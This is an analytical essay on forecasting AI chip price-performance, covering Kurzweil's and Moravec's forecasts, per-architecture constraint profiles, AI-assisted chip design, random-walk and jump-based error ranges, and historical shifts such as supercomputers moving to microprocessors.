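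Kurzweil's forecast for about 2023 was also too high. He expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. AMD's RX 7600, the graphics card that the LessWrong post added to Kurzweil's plot, delivers about 8 × 10¹³ per $1,000 in 32-bit arithmetic, 250 times less. One commenter pointed to the much higher 8-bit performance of Nvidia's RTX 4090, but the forecast is still about 50 times too high by that measure.

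A former chip designer who replied to the post thought progress was slowing down. By this commenter's estimate, successive hundredfold gains in performance per dollar took 6 years, then 9, then 11. The doubling time would therefore have lengthened from 0.9 to 1.7 years, whereas in a super-exponential trend it would shorten. Coyle and Hampton also found a slowdown.

Defenders of the steeper curve reply that today's prices do not reflect all of the progress. Another commenter cited reports that Nvidia's profit margins were 80–90% and argued that competition could therefore cut the price of computing roughly tenfold without better chips. The former designer answered that such figures may cover only the bare chip, leaving out packaging, testing and research, and that AMD's accounts showed little room for price cuts. Competition could probably still lower Nvidia's prices a good deal, but this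 would be a one-time gain that would not make later chips improve faster.

### A successor, but not which one or when

Even a correct long-run trend would not identify the next technology. Kurzweil conceded this at an *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), where he said that at least twenty technologies were candidates to replace the shrinking of transistors and that nobody could necessarily anticipate which would succeed. He favoured three-dimensional circuits made of carbon nanotubes and expected transistor shrinking to be exhausted by 2019. Manufacturers now stack memory, as in HBM, but the gains in AI computing since then have come mostly from silicon chips.

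The best reply is that forecasting total computing power doesn't require predicting which kind of chip will provide it. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec extrapolated past trends and predicted that cheap machines would have enough computing power to match the brain in the 2020s. An online extract from his book, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, puts the requirement at about 100 million MIPS. The RTX 4090, a GPU that sold for $1,600, performs about 83 trillion 32-bit operations per second, or 83 million MIPS if one operation counts as one instruction. Whether or not Moravec was right about the brain, his hardware forecast was about right, even though his data barely covered GPUs, if at all.

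That is a success for the method, but the test was lenient because "the 2020s" allows a ten-year window. A forecast could get the decade right and still be off by a factor of ten in the year a buyer or a government cares about.

The changes in the long series also differ in kind from a move between chip architectures. Kurzweil's paradigms are different kinds of switch, such as the relay, the valve and the transistor. Groq's and Cerebras's chips use silicon transistors, as GPUs do, and Nordhaus would place them all in the microprocessor stage. A defender can answer that the series also includes many design changes within each stage, such as parallel processing and on-chip caches. But if so, designers needed those changes just to keep up the long-run rate. A forecaster who adopts this view should treat a new architecture as part of the growth already forecast, because adding a jump for it would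 count it twice.

### Winners only, and changing tasks

The long series also consist mostly of successful machines. Kurzweil chose famous ones, and Moravec suggested that the points for the 1990s cluster more tightly because competition was driving out weak machines faster. Nordhaus reduced the problem by reporting the median machine of each period, but could include only machines with recorded prices and speeds. Nobody can yet tell whether wafer-sized chips will fit the trend, as transistors turned out to.

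Choosing the best machines also raises the level of the trend. In Epoch AI's data, the chip with the best performance per dollar, Google's TPU v6e, is about 2.6 times as good as the average chip that companies bought in late 2025. That gap equals more than two years of progress, although part of it comes from pricing TPUs at cost. Defenders of the trend can say that buyers also choose the best machines, so those machines show where the market is heading. This argument is reasonable over decades but weaker over a few years, because most of the money in 2025 still went to Nvidia's chips, which gave less performance per dollar on paper.

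The machines also did different work. Nordhaus measured early devices by how fast they could add, computers from the 1940s to the 1970s by formulas that included memory and word length, and later ones by how fast they ran suites of real programs. Joining these measures could introduce drift, so Nordhaus checked the index by having a modern PC carry out a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The PC was 470 billion times as fast as a person on this test and 410 billion times as fast according to the index, which is close for a series that spans a century and a half. Nordhaus also argued that any bias understates progress, because early machines could not have done most of what modern ones do.

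The check covers only basic arithmetic, and on more complex work the choice of test matters more. From 1992 to 2002, performance per dollar rose about 180-fold on one set of PC benchmarks and about 490-fold on Nordhaus's index. Coyle and Hampton found that progress in later processors also depended on the measure. The speed of a single task began to improve more slowly after 2005, but the number of tasks a processor could handle at once kept growing at the old rate until about 2015.

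For AI chips, the number format makes an even larger difference. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts only 32-bit operations, which keeps the series consistent but misses most of the gain from tensor cores and shorter formats. On the RTX 4090, that gain is about eightfold, equivalent to five years of progress.

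## The case for a separate forecast for each architecture

A forecaster can't use a long-run trend to predict which technology will come next or when. Shafiq and Biewer want to find out by tracking each class of architecture separately. They would identify what limits each class, follow the attempts to fix it, and estimate how much the chips would improve if those attempts succeeded.

Shafiq and Biewer begin with how varied AI chips have become. Besides GPUs and on-chip-memory designs such as Groq's and Cerebras's, they list chips from d-Matrix that calculate in or beside the memory, and chips from FuriosaAI that use a larger building block than ordinary matrix multiplication. SambaNova's chips lay a model's operations out across the silicon so that data flows from one to the next, and Taalas builds a particular kind of model permanently into the circuits. As signs that these designs are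 more than speculative, they cite the $20 billion Nvidia paid to license Groq's technology and a May 2026 report that Anthropic was discussing a purchase from Fractile, another designer of on-chip-memory chips.

Each chip design faces a different obstacle, and a trend fitted to GPUs reflects only how quickly engineers have overcome the obstacles GPUs face. Shafiq and Biewer give electricity as an example. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, uses the efficiency of Nvidia's chips to forecast how much power a leading AI company will need. Chips like d-Matrix's could save a lot of energy by moving data over shorter distances. If they halved the electricity needed for each calculation, a company could do twice as many calculations with the power it already had, and a forecaster could not have predicted that from Nvidia's record.

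This is a good reason to think that GPU trends can miss jumps from other architectures. But Shafiq and Biewer don't estimate how large or how likely such jumps are, so it's unclear how much this matters.

AI chips may also be growing more alike. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) argues that AI models change too often for a chip with fixed functions to keep its advantage, so successful accelerators are becoming more programmable, like GPUs. If so, forecasters might not need a separate forecast for every design. But programmability doesn't remove physical limits, so a Groq chip would still run out of on-chip memory even with perfect software.

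### Three layers of constraints

Shafiq and Biewer sort the obstacles into three layers. The first is the design of the architecture, including its memory and number formats. The second is the process of designing and manufacturing chips. The third is deployment, meaning the software, networks and operating methods that determine how much work an installed chip does. The table lists their examples of constraints, with developments that could relieve them.

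| Architecture class | What holds it back | What could relieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer-scale chips (Cerebras) | TSMC's capacity to make wafer-scale connections in volume | A process that TSMC can run at larger scale |
| On-chip-memory chips (Groq) | Density and cost of SRAM; the number of chips a large model needs | Denser memory, or better links between chips |
| GPUs | Low utilisation; different demands from training and inference | Better software, or separate chips for prefill and decode |

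One proposal is for forecasters to keep a profile of each architecture class, recording the current constraints at each layer and tracking the inventions and investments aimed at them. Forecasters would then model how removing a particular constraint would affect that class and, in turn, AI progress.

Groq's chip shows how a profile might work. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up 140 GB. The weights alone would fill about 610 first-generation chips, which hold 0.23 GB each, but only 280 Groq 3 chips, which hold 0.5 GB each. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue that specialised accelerators need denser on-chip memory than current SRAM can provide. SRAM cells stopped shrinking between the 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre generations of manufacturing. To double capacity again, designers would therefore have to give more of each chip to memory, stack memory on top of the processor or find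 a replacement for SRAM. A forecaster who knew this might expect capacity to grow slowly unless one of these methods worked, and to jump if it did. They couldn't work this out from the GPU trend.

The gain from removing a constraint also depends on which constraint comes next. Ten times as much memory per chip would not make Groq's system ten times as good if traffic between chips then held it back. A useful profile would have to estimate where the second limit lies, which is probably harder than identifying the first. Shafiq and Biewer don't explain how to do this.

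Developments in chip manufacturing might give forecasters some warning of a new architecture. Cerebras could build its wafer-sized chip only because TSMC developed a custom process to connect dozens of dies, the rectangles that a manufacturer would normally cut apart and sell as separate chips. Someone following TSMC's work might have anticipated the chip before it went on sale.

Changes in deployment are easier to miss because the chip's specifications can stay the same. Shafiq and Biewer cite Nvidia's Rubin CPX platform, announced in September 2025, which assigned prefill to one set of GPUs and decode to another. Matching each set to its task raised utilisation without raising peak FLOP/s.

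### Earlier forecasts that split up the trend

Lennart Heim made a similar case in *Transformative AI and Compute*, a four-part series from 2021 on computing power and AI timelines, arguing that no single model explains progress in hardware. Moore's law, which holds that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, described the speed of general-purpose processors fairly well until about 2005. Their speed then grew more slowly, and manufacturers began putting several cores on one chip. Heim concluded that Moore's law is useful within an era but doesn't capture a change of architecture, such as AI researchers' move from general-purpose processors to GPUs. That move raised the computing power available to AI much faster than transistor counts alone would suggest.

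Heim also described when a larger jump would be likely. A chip built for one task can be far more efficient than a flexible one, but only if the task stays the same and enough people want it done. Bitcoin mining meets both conditions. Every miner repeats the same calculation, and specialised mining chips outperform general ones by orders of magnitude. In 2021, there was enough demand for AI, but AI models did not all rely on one fixed calculation. If AI developers settled on a few basic operations, Heim expected specialised chips might bring gains of a similar size. A forecaster could therefore track how quickly AI models are changing as well as developments in chip design.

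Heim's series *Transformative AI and Compute* divides future progress into improvements within the current paradigm, savings from mass production, new paradigms and "unknown unknowns". It does not turn these categories into a forecasting method. An appendix adds research questions and a list of AI hardware start-ups, which Heim described as more of a draft.

Splitting progress into its sources doesn't automatically make a forecast more accurate. In a 2020 report on AI timelines that Heim discussed, the researcher Ajeya Cotra sketched how computing per dollar could rise about 144-fold in 20 years. Better transistors would contribute a factor of 3, chip designs suited to deep learning a factor of 6, and three kinds of economic saving a factor of 2 each. That is growth of about 1.28-fold a year, but Epoch AI has measured about 1.5-fold a year since 2023. Progress could still slow enough for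 the 20-year average to match Cotra's. So far, though, a forecaster would have done better with a single trend of 1.4-fold or 1.5-fold a year.

The semiconductor industry had been tracking bottlenecks for much longer. From the late 1990s to 2016, industry associations published the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors*, which projected the features of future chips up to 15 years ahead. Its tables used colours to show which targets manufacturers knew how to meet and which nobody yet did. The *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* later replaced it.

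The roadmaps are the closest precedent for Shafiq and Biewer's profiles, and their record suggests that such profiles can be badly wrong. The 2001 edition projected clock speeds above 20 gigahertz by 2016, but heat kept most processors to around 4. Hundreds of specialists with access to the manufacturers had listed the obstacles in detail and still misjudged one of the most important. Companies also used the roadmaps to coordinate their research, which helped the targets come true, and outside forecasters don't have that advantage.

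### Can AI speed up the design of specialised chips?

Shafiq and Biewer also expect AI to speed up chip design. They cite Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, who said adapting the company's library of basic circuits to a new manufacturing process used to take eight people about ten months. An AI tool now does it overnight on one GPU. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, expects the whole design cycle to shrink from about 18 months to weeks.

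Faster and cheaper design would help specialised chips most, because they sell in smaller numbers. Suppose a design costs $500 million. That is $100 per chip if the company sells 5 million GPUs, but $10,000 per chip if it sells 50,000 specialised chips. Halving the design cost would save $50 on each GPU and $5,000 on each specialised chip, which could make some specialised designs worth building.

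The start-up Ricursive Intelligence has raised $335 million to pursue this idea. Its co-founder Anna Goldie, quoted in Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026), said that companies must choose their chips very selectively because each takes between six months and two years to design. With a one-week cycle, which is still an ambition, they could make custom chips for all kinds of uses. In November 2026, Ricursive released a general version of the AI model behind its design platform, but the results reported in DonanımHaber's *Google'ın eski çip mimarları, sıfırdan çip tasarlayabilen yapay zekâ geliştirdi* come from software coding tests, which provide little evidence of how quickly it can design a chip.

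Jalapeño, OpenAI's first processor for running language models, provides the best evidence from an existing chip. According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), AI helped the team get from initial design to tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory, in nine months. In Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, put the usual time at 18 months to two years. By that estimate, the team roughly halved the design stage.

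AI probably deserves only part of the credit. OpenAI (2026) also credited its partner Broadcom's expertise and the joint development of hardware and software when it announced the chip in June. Ho said the work with OpenAI's coding models began in November 2025, and the first chips were coming online by May 2026. A nine-month design stage that ended before May must have started by August 2025, so the work with those models apparently began partway through.

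The nine months also leave out much of the project, because they start with the first code describing the chip's logic. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out, with design work beginning in mid-2024. OpenAI plans to start deploying the chip by the end of 2026, about two and a half years after design work began. Even an instant design stage would have saved only nine months of that time.

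Many chips also need more than one round of manufacturing. WFTV's *AI agents take on coordination work in chip development* reports a 2026 survey by Siemens and Wilson Research Group in which only 5% of respondents said their first manufactured version was good enough, down from 14.4% in 2024. Harry Foster, who leads the research, warned against blaming a single cause. The survey suggests that faster design has not yet made the whole process reliable, though it doesn't show that AI tools make designs worse.

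Vendors report much larger gains on individual tasks. Cadence, which makes chip design software, says its AI agents cut a five-week round of checking to less than a day. Its competitor Synopsys claims its agents typically halve the work of turning a specification into checked code, which takes a team four to six months. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* notes that all such figures come from vendors or their customers. Gains are harder to find in physical layout, where a single run of the software can take days or weeks. Synopsys plans to make its agents generally available at the end of 2026, with people still approving the main steps, according to Tom's Hardware's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*.

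The start-up Architect Labs has come closest to a cycle of weeks. Two people specified its Redwood chip, and the company says AI then produced and checked the logic and wrote the firmware in under two weeks. But Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* points out that Redwood has never reached tape-out. It runs on a reprogrammable chip, and its claimed efficiency is a projection.

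People still choose the architecture in nearly all of these projects, though AI has begun to contribute ideas. In Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*, researchers at Berkeley describe a system that took two days to invent a rule for deciding which data a processor should keep in its cache. The rule beat the previous best by 5.3% on one set of tests. On an older and more heavily studied set, 18 days of work produced a 0.9% improvement. The researchers said the system still needed a lot of human guidance.

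By late 2026, AI had helped one well-funded team halve one stage of development, but nobody had taken an advanced AI chip from idea to production in weeks. Even a nine-month design stage still matters for forecasting. If design times keep falling, competitors could respond sooner, and the product roadmaps that support short-range extrapolation will give less warning. But GPU designers use the same tools, so some of the acceleration should also show up in the GPU trend.

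### Who would use it, and could anyone maintain it?

LessWrong readers questioned whether a small team could carry out the proposal. Max Hawkins, a researcher at Georgia Tech, warned that covering the whole industry both broadly and in depth would quickly exhaust the team's resources. Shafiq and Biewer name six kinds of chip, including GPUs, so profiling each at three layers would mean keeping at least 18 sets of constraints up to date. Some would change quickly. For example, Nvidia had shelved Rubin CPX by its 2026 developer conference, according to Tom's Hardware.

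Hawkins also asked what the extra detail would add, who would benefit, and whether the result would be a more academic version of SemiAnalysis, the chip research firm. Shafiq, who comments on the forum as Farhan, replied that there were quite a few ideas about this but they needed more work. The original post suggests two audiences, people who forecast AI progress and officials who set limits on chips. Officials have the more immediate need, since a rule based on DRAM bandwidth can fail to cover a chip without DRAM, but they could fix that rule without a forecast for every architecture.

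Another reader asked whether the AI 2027 forecast had already allowed for new architectures. Shafiq's reply discussed packaging and software but did not settle the question. Dean's 9% adjustment for 2027 did allow for new architectures. A profile of inference chips would be worth the effort if it could show that this figure was much too low or too high.

Hawkins instead proposed measuring every kind of chip by how much uncertainty its computations resolve. Shafiq was interested but asked how such a measure could rate a chip independently of the program it runs. Hawkins answered that the specification sheet could list the chip's maximum capacity, while the amount of work done would depend on the program and its data. Forecasters could use both proposals. A forecaster with a separate model for each architecture still needs a common unit to add the results, but that unit can't be used to predict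 how soon TSMC will be able to make more wafer-sized chips.

Shafiq and Biewer said they were at an early stage and expected to publish a detailed methodology. In the comments, Shafiq wrote that they were still gathering feedback and had not chosen a modelling approach. They do not appear to have published a methodology by early December 2026, so nobody can yet compare their forecasts with a GPU trend.

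## Whether a trend's error range can cover a jump

If a trend forecast has a wide enough error range, the range would cover a jump from a new architecture. Defenders of extrapolation could then answer Shafiq and Biewer without modelling any architecture separately. Whether that works depends on how the forecaster derives the error range.

### What a fitted line measures

Most trends in AI hardware come from log-linear fits, which find the straight line closest to the logarithms of past chips' performance:

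log(performance) = a + b × year + e

The slope b is the growth rate, a sets the level, and the residual e is each chip's distance above or below the line.

Published error ranges often cover only the uncertainty in a trend's slope. Epoch AI fitted a line to 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that 32-bit price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72. Over five years, that interval implies a 3.6-fold to 4.7-fold gain. Future gains shouldn't be expected to stay in that range, because the interval measures how precisely the data determine the past average. It tends to narrow as the sample grows, even if the future is no easier to predict.

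A fuller error range also includes the residuals, the distances between individual chips and the trend line. In a sample of GPUs, these reflect only the kinds of variation already seen among GPUs, such as overpriced GPUs and unusually good generations. They can't be used to estimate how far from the line a chip that keeps an AI model's weights in on-chip memory would fall, because the sample includes no such chip, and adding more GPUs wouldn't change that.

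Even a jump within the sample can be hard to see. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) fits a line to Nvidia's best data-centre GPUs of each year from 2007 to 2025. The line explains 98% of the variation in 16-bit performance, even though hardware support for 16-bit numbers and then tensor cores raised performance roughly tenfold during that period. On a logarithmic scale, a tenfold gain is only about a quarter of the total rise of about 6,400-fold, and it mostly makes the fitted line steeper.

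### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, developed an error range that widens with time. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the logarithm of cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. In a log-linear fit, a surprisingly good year has no effect on the next one, which returns to the trend line. In a random walk, each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so the shocks accumulate. The random walk seems closer to how chips improve, since designers build on a good generation.

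To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster starts from the latest value and adds τ times the average change over the past m years. In the simplest case, where the shocks are independent and K is known, the variance of the forecast error is:

K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from the new shocks, one for each year of the forecast. The second comes from error in the estimated growth rate. An average of m yearly changes has a variance of K²/m, and the forecaster multiplies that average by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ². The second term is larger than the first when the forecast covers more years than the record. If the forecaster also has to estimate K from the same few years, the range widens further.

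Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date using only the data available then. They made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, each based on six years of data and looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond could match the larger errors by assuming that the shocks are correlated, so that one good year makes another more likely. Forecasts based on more years of data were better, up to the 16 years they tested.

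This test gives some support to extrapolation. Several of the cost series contain structural breaks, where the trend changes. Farmer and Lafond left these in, so the measured errors include the effect of past breaks, which were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. They also looked for shocks more extreme than a normal distribution would produce and found little sign of them.

However, most of the 53 technologies are chemicals, and only four are hardware: transistors, DRAM, hard disks and laser diodes. Surprises in chemical prices may be a poor guide to surprises in AI chips, because a cheaper way to make polystyrene leaves the product the same, while a new architecture can change both the chip and what it is good at.

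Adding production data probably wouldn't solve the problem. Under Wright's law, cost falls with the total number of units ever made, rather than with time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on Wright's law with forecasts based on time and found that those based on Wright's law were only slightly better. In the vast majority of cases, the two forecasts missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

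### An error range for GPU price-performance

The formula needs a growth rate, the length of the record and a value for K. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit performance per dollar of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs grew 40.8% a year from 2007 to 2025, which gives a record of 18 yearly changes.

They don't estimate K, but estimates for other technologies suggest a plausible value. Farmer and Lafond put it at 0.24 for transistors, 0.32 for hard disks and 0.38 for DRAM. They also found that K tends to be higher for technologies that improve faster, and their fitted relationship gives 0.28 for one that improves as fast as GPUs. Epoch AI's sales data are consistent with this. The chips companies bought in 2024 gave 23% more performance per dollar than those they bought in 2023, and the chips they bought in 2025 gave 91% more than those of 2024. The standard deviation of these two changes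 on a natural logarithmic scale is 0.31, though two changes are too few for a reliable estimate. The calculation below uses 0.3.

Five years ahead, the variance is 0.3² × (5 + 25/18), or about 0.575, and its square root is 0.76. A 95% range extends 1.96 times that far on each side of the forecast, which means dividing or multiplying the forecast by 4.4. The forecast is for growth of 1.408⁵, or 5.5-fold. The table compares this range with the one from Epoch AI's slope alone.

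| Method | Forecast gain over five years | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty in the slope only (Epoch AI, 32-bit) | 4.1-fold | 3.6 to 4.7-fold |
| Random walk, independent shocks (16-bit) | 5.5-fold | 1.3 to 24-fold |
| Random walk, correlated shocks (16-bit) | 5.5-fold | 0.8 to 39-fold |

The random walk gives a far wider range, which can cover a modest jump. If a new architecture tripled price-performance and progress otherwise followed the trend, the gain would be about 17-fold, which is inside the range even with independent shocks. A tenfold jump would bring the gain to 55-fold, which is outside the range whether shocks are independent or correlated. Under the model, the chance of ending up at least tenfold above the trend is about 0.1% with independent shocks and about 1% with correlated shocks.

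The range is much narrower over shorter periods. One year ahead, it runs from 0.8-fold to 2.6-fold, so even a doubling on top of the trend would fall outside it. The five-year range covers a threefold jump only because five years of ordinary shocks can add up to that much. A government setting a chip limit for next year therefore can't count on the range to cover such a jump.

### Adding jumps to the model

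A forecaster who thinks larger jumps are possible can add them directly. Suppose that jumps arrive at random at an average rate of λ per year, and that each adds an amount to the logarithm of price-performance with mean j and standard deviation s. If μ is now the yearly growth of log price-performance between jumps, the total change over τ years has:

mean = μτ + λτj

variance = K²(τ + τ²/m) + λτ(j² + s²)

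The variance includes j² because the forecaster doesn't know how many jumps will arrive, even if every jump is the same size.

The forecaster also has to avoid counting past jumps twice. In Nvidia's record, the 40.8% growth rate already includes whatever 16-bit hardware and tensor cores contributed. As a rough illustration, suppose these contributed one tenfold jump in price-performance in 18 years. Without that jump, growth would have been about 24% a year. Adding back one tenfold jump every 18 years, on average, brings the average growth rate back to 40.8%, so the mean forecast on the logarithmic scale is still 5.5-fold over five years.

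The distribution around that average is very different. There is a 76% chance of no jump, with a typical gain of about threefold, and a 24% chance of at least one jump, with a typical gain of 29-fold or more. The variance rises from 0.575 to about 2.05. The median gain falls to about fourfold, but the chance of finishing at least tenfold above the trend rises from 0.1% to about 7%. The trend line's 5.5-fold gain lies between the two typical outcomes, and a symmetrical error range around it would be misleading however wide the forecaster made it.

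All of this depends on λ, which nobody knows for AI chips.

### What a record without jumps can rule out

Suppose that a forecaster looks back over 16 years of chip releases, about the span of Epoch AI's 470 GPUs, and finds no jump. It's tempting to set λ to zero. But jumps could be fairly common and still fail to appear in 16 years. If they arrive at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none in n years is:

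P(no jump) = e^(−λn)

If no jump has occurred in n years, the highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that gives a 5% chance of seeing none. That rate is λ = ln(20)/n, or almost exactly 3/n, so statisticians call this the rule of three. For 16 years without a jump, it is about 0.19 jumps a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one jump in the next five years is 1 − e^(−0.19 × 5), or about 61%.

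The 61% is an upper limit, not an estimate of the probability of a jump. Estimating a single probability requires a prior for λ, and the result depends heavily on which one is chosen. With the same data, a prior that treats every rate as equally likely gives 24%, while the Jeffreys prior, a common choice that gives more weight to low rates, gives 13%.

A forecaster would need about 142 years without a jump to bring the upper limit on the five-year chance down to 10%, and no AI chip has a record that long. If tensor cores count as one jump in 18 years, the best estimate of λ is 0.056 per year, and the 95% upper limit is 0.26. At that upper limit, the chance of another jump within five years would be 73%.

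The rule of three also assumes that jumps arrive independently and at a constant rate, which is doubtful when investment in new chip designs is growing. The forecaster must decide what counts as a jump before looking at the data, and the record must be complete enough to show one. The assumption most likely to fail is that future jumps will come from the same process that produced the past record. Sixteen years of GPU releases can put an upper limit on the estimated rate of jumps among GPUs, but they provide very little evidence about chips that the dataset leaves out, so even the 0.19 limit doesn't strictly apply to those chips.

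### How often other technologies have jumped

If AI chips have too short a record, a forecaster can look at other technologies. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) looked for jumps in areas from ship size to superconductors. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarised the results for 37 trends, though some of the totals are based on 38.

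AI Impacts measured each jump by how many years early it came:

size in years = (progress since the last data point ÷ past progress per year) − years since that point

Suppose a measure had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. If it is now 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five years, which is a 95-year jump. AI Impacts called jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and jumps of at least 100 years large. Researchers then judged whether each jump was robust, meaning a clear break from an established trend rather than a stray point in noisy data.

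Grace reported ten events that caused large robust jumps and five that caused moderate ones. The ten include the first transatlantic telegraph, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and nuclear weapons. Another 48 events were ahead of a trend by at least ten years, but the trends were too unclear for the gap to mean much. On average, a trend had a large robust jump about once every thousand years, which would put the chance of one in the next five years at 0.5%.

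AI Impacts describes its jump frequencies as a loose upper bound because its researchers were looking for jumps. They collected about ninety suggestions through social media, a bounty and other sources, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes (AI Impacts, 2019). A random set of trends would probably have fewer jumps.

That argument works well for the share of trends that ever had a jump, which was 32% for large robust jumps. It's less convincing for the yearly rate, because some of the series cover thousands of years in which people built or measured very little, and those years lower the average. Of new data points, 1.4% were large robust jumps. If each generation of GPUs counts as one point and a new one arrives every two years, the chance of such a jump over five years would be about 3.5%, seven times the figure based on calendar years.

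A bigger problem with applying either figure to chips is that a jump measured in years of past progress has to be much larger in a field that already moves fast. At 40.8% growth a year, a tenfold gain in price-performance equals 6.7 years of progress, so AI Impacts would not count it as even a moderate jump. A moderate jump would have to be about 31-fold, and a large one about 700 trillion-fold. The low rate of hundred-year jumps is therefore almost no help in estimating the chance of a tenfold gain from a new chip.

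The investigation doesn't provide a rate for computing hardware either, because none of its 21 completed case studies covers the speed or price of computers. The nearest cases had no jumps above its ten-year threshold. Chess program ratings had no such jump between 1984 and 2018, although one point in 2008 was four years ahead of the trend. AlexNet, a neural network that greatly improved image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. The capacity of transatlantic cables also stayed close to its trend, even though the industry moved from copper to optical fibre. The cable result is encouraging for extrapolating across a change of technology, but a jump of several years could still have occurred without reaching the threshold.

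AI Impacts also found more jumps in product features, such as the size of a ship, than in performance measures closer to a product's purpose, such as how much cotton a person could clean in a day. The 16 features averaged 4.6 jumps each, including less robust ones. The six performance measures averaged 0.3 each, and none of those jumps was large. The samples are small, but they suggest that a forecaster should expect more jumps in a chip feature such as memory bandwidth than in the cost of running a model.

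A jump may also mean that the old growth rate no longer applies. Grace counted 15 trends in which the rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one change coincided with a jump. For example, after a new class of superconductors appeared in the 1980s, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.4. Grace called this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for chips, the jump model above is too conservative, because it assumes growth returns to its old rate after each jump.

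### Jumps that forecasters could have seen coming

The model treats jumps as random, but some of the events in Grace's list were partly predictable. By 1919, aircraft had been getting faster for years and were already much faster than ships, but they couldn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When one did, the record speed roughly quadrupled because it reflected years of steady improvement all at once. Intercontinental missiles followed a similar pattern in 1957. Grace argues that someone who tracked rockets separately could plausibly have predicted that jump, whereas the record for aircraft and ships showed no sign of it.

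This is probably the best statistical argument for following each architecture separately. A chip with on-chip memory could improve for years without affecting the market because it holds too little data, then suddenly matter once a useful model fits on an affordable number of chips. A forecaster who had followed the chip's memory capacity could raise λ as that point approached, instead of using the same rate every year.

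Separate tracking would still leave a lot of uncertainty. Farmer and Lafond show how to calculate the chance that one technology will overtake another by comparing the expected gap between them with the combined variance of the two forecasts. Suppose a rival chip has half the GPU's price-performance but improves by 70% a year, compared with the GPU's 41%, and its record contains only four yearly changes. At those rates, it would overtake the GPU after 3.7 years. With K at 0.3 for both chips and independent shocks, the chance that it would be ahead after five years is only about 58%. Even an 18-year record would raise that to only 59%, because most of the uncertainty comes from future shocks.

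## What past changes of chip architecture did to the trend

Aircraft and telegraph cables are of limited use for forecasting AI chips. Computing has had its own changes of architecture, and four of them left enough data to analyze. The main questions for each are how fast the old trend was rising, how many years' worth of that growth the new design delivered, whether a forecast fitted only to the old class would have missed the jump, and what warning there was.

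A jump converts into years like this:

years of progress = ln(size of jump) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

### Supercomputers built from ordinary microprocessors

From the 1970s to the early 1990s, the fastest computers mostly ran on vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers. Cray, the best-known maker, designed them for scientific work. Peak speed rose from 160 million FLOP/s in the Cray-1 of 1976 to 16 billion in the C90 of 1991. That hundredfold gain works out to about 36% a year, but much of it came from using 16 processors instead of one. The peak speed of a single Cray processor grew by only about 13% a year.

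Extending that line to 1997 gives about 100 billion FLOP/s, but Intel's ASCI Red reached a peak of about 1.45 trillion that year, 14 times as much and nearly nine years ahead of the line. Intel built it from more than 7,000 Pentium Pro processors, an ordinary commercial chip. Each one reached about 200 million FLOP/s, a fifth of what a C90 processor could do, so a forecaster who tracked the speed of the best processor would have recorded a decline. The gain came from the number of processors, because mass-produced chips were cheap enough to buy by the thousand. Part of the gain also came from higher spending, since ASCI Red was an unusually large purchase.

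The TOP500 list, which has ranked the 500 fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993, shows the same changeover with no obvious break in the trend. Vector machines made up about two-thirds of the first list and less than a tenth by 2002. The list's combined speed rose from about 1.1 trillion to 375 trillion FLOP/s in the ten years from June 1993, or 1.8-fold a year. The largest jump of the period came from the old architecture in 2002, when Japan's Earth Simulator, a vector machine, ran five times as fast as the previous leader. That was nearly three years of progress at the list's average rate. IBM overtook it in 2004 with a machine made of microprocessors.

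This looks more like a change in growth rate, from about 1.36-fold a year to 1.8-fold, than a one-time jump. The comparison is loose because the first rate uses the peak speed of the best Cray and the second uses the measured speed of a whole list. The faster growth lasted until about 2013. Over the next ten years, the list's total speed grew only about 1.4-fold a year even as GPUs spread through it, so a forecaster who expected GPUs to accelerate growth would have been wrong.

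In 1989, Eugene Brooks of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory was already predicting that microprocessors, which he called "killer micros", would replace vector processors in supercomputing. Public data alone supported this prediction, since microprocessors were improving by roughly 50% a year and vector processors by 13%. The date was harder to predict because it depended on how soon programmers could learn to split a calculation across thousands of chips.

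### Bitcoin's move to dedicated chips

Bitcoin miners compete to find a number that gives a small enough result when run through a fixed scrambling function, called a hash. Trial and error is the only practical method, so miners want as many hashes as possible per dollar and per joule of energy. Taylor (2017) traced how mining moved from general-purpose processors (CPUs) to GPUs, then to field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), whose circuits the owner can rewire after purchase, and finally to application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which can only mine.

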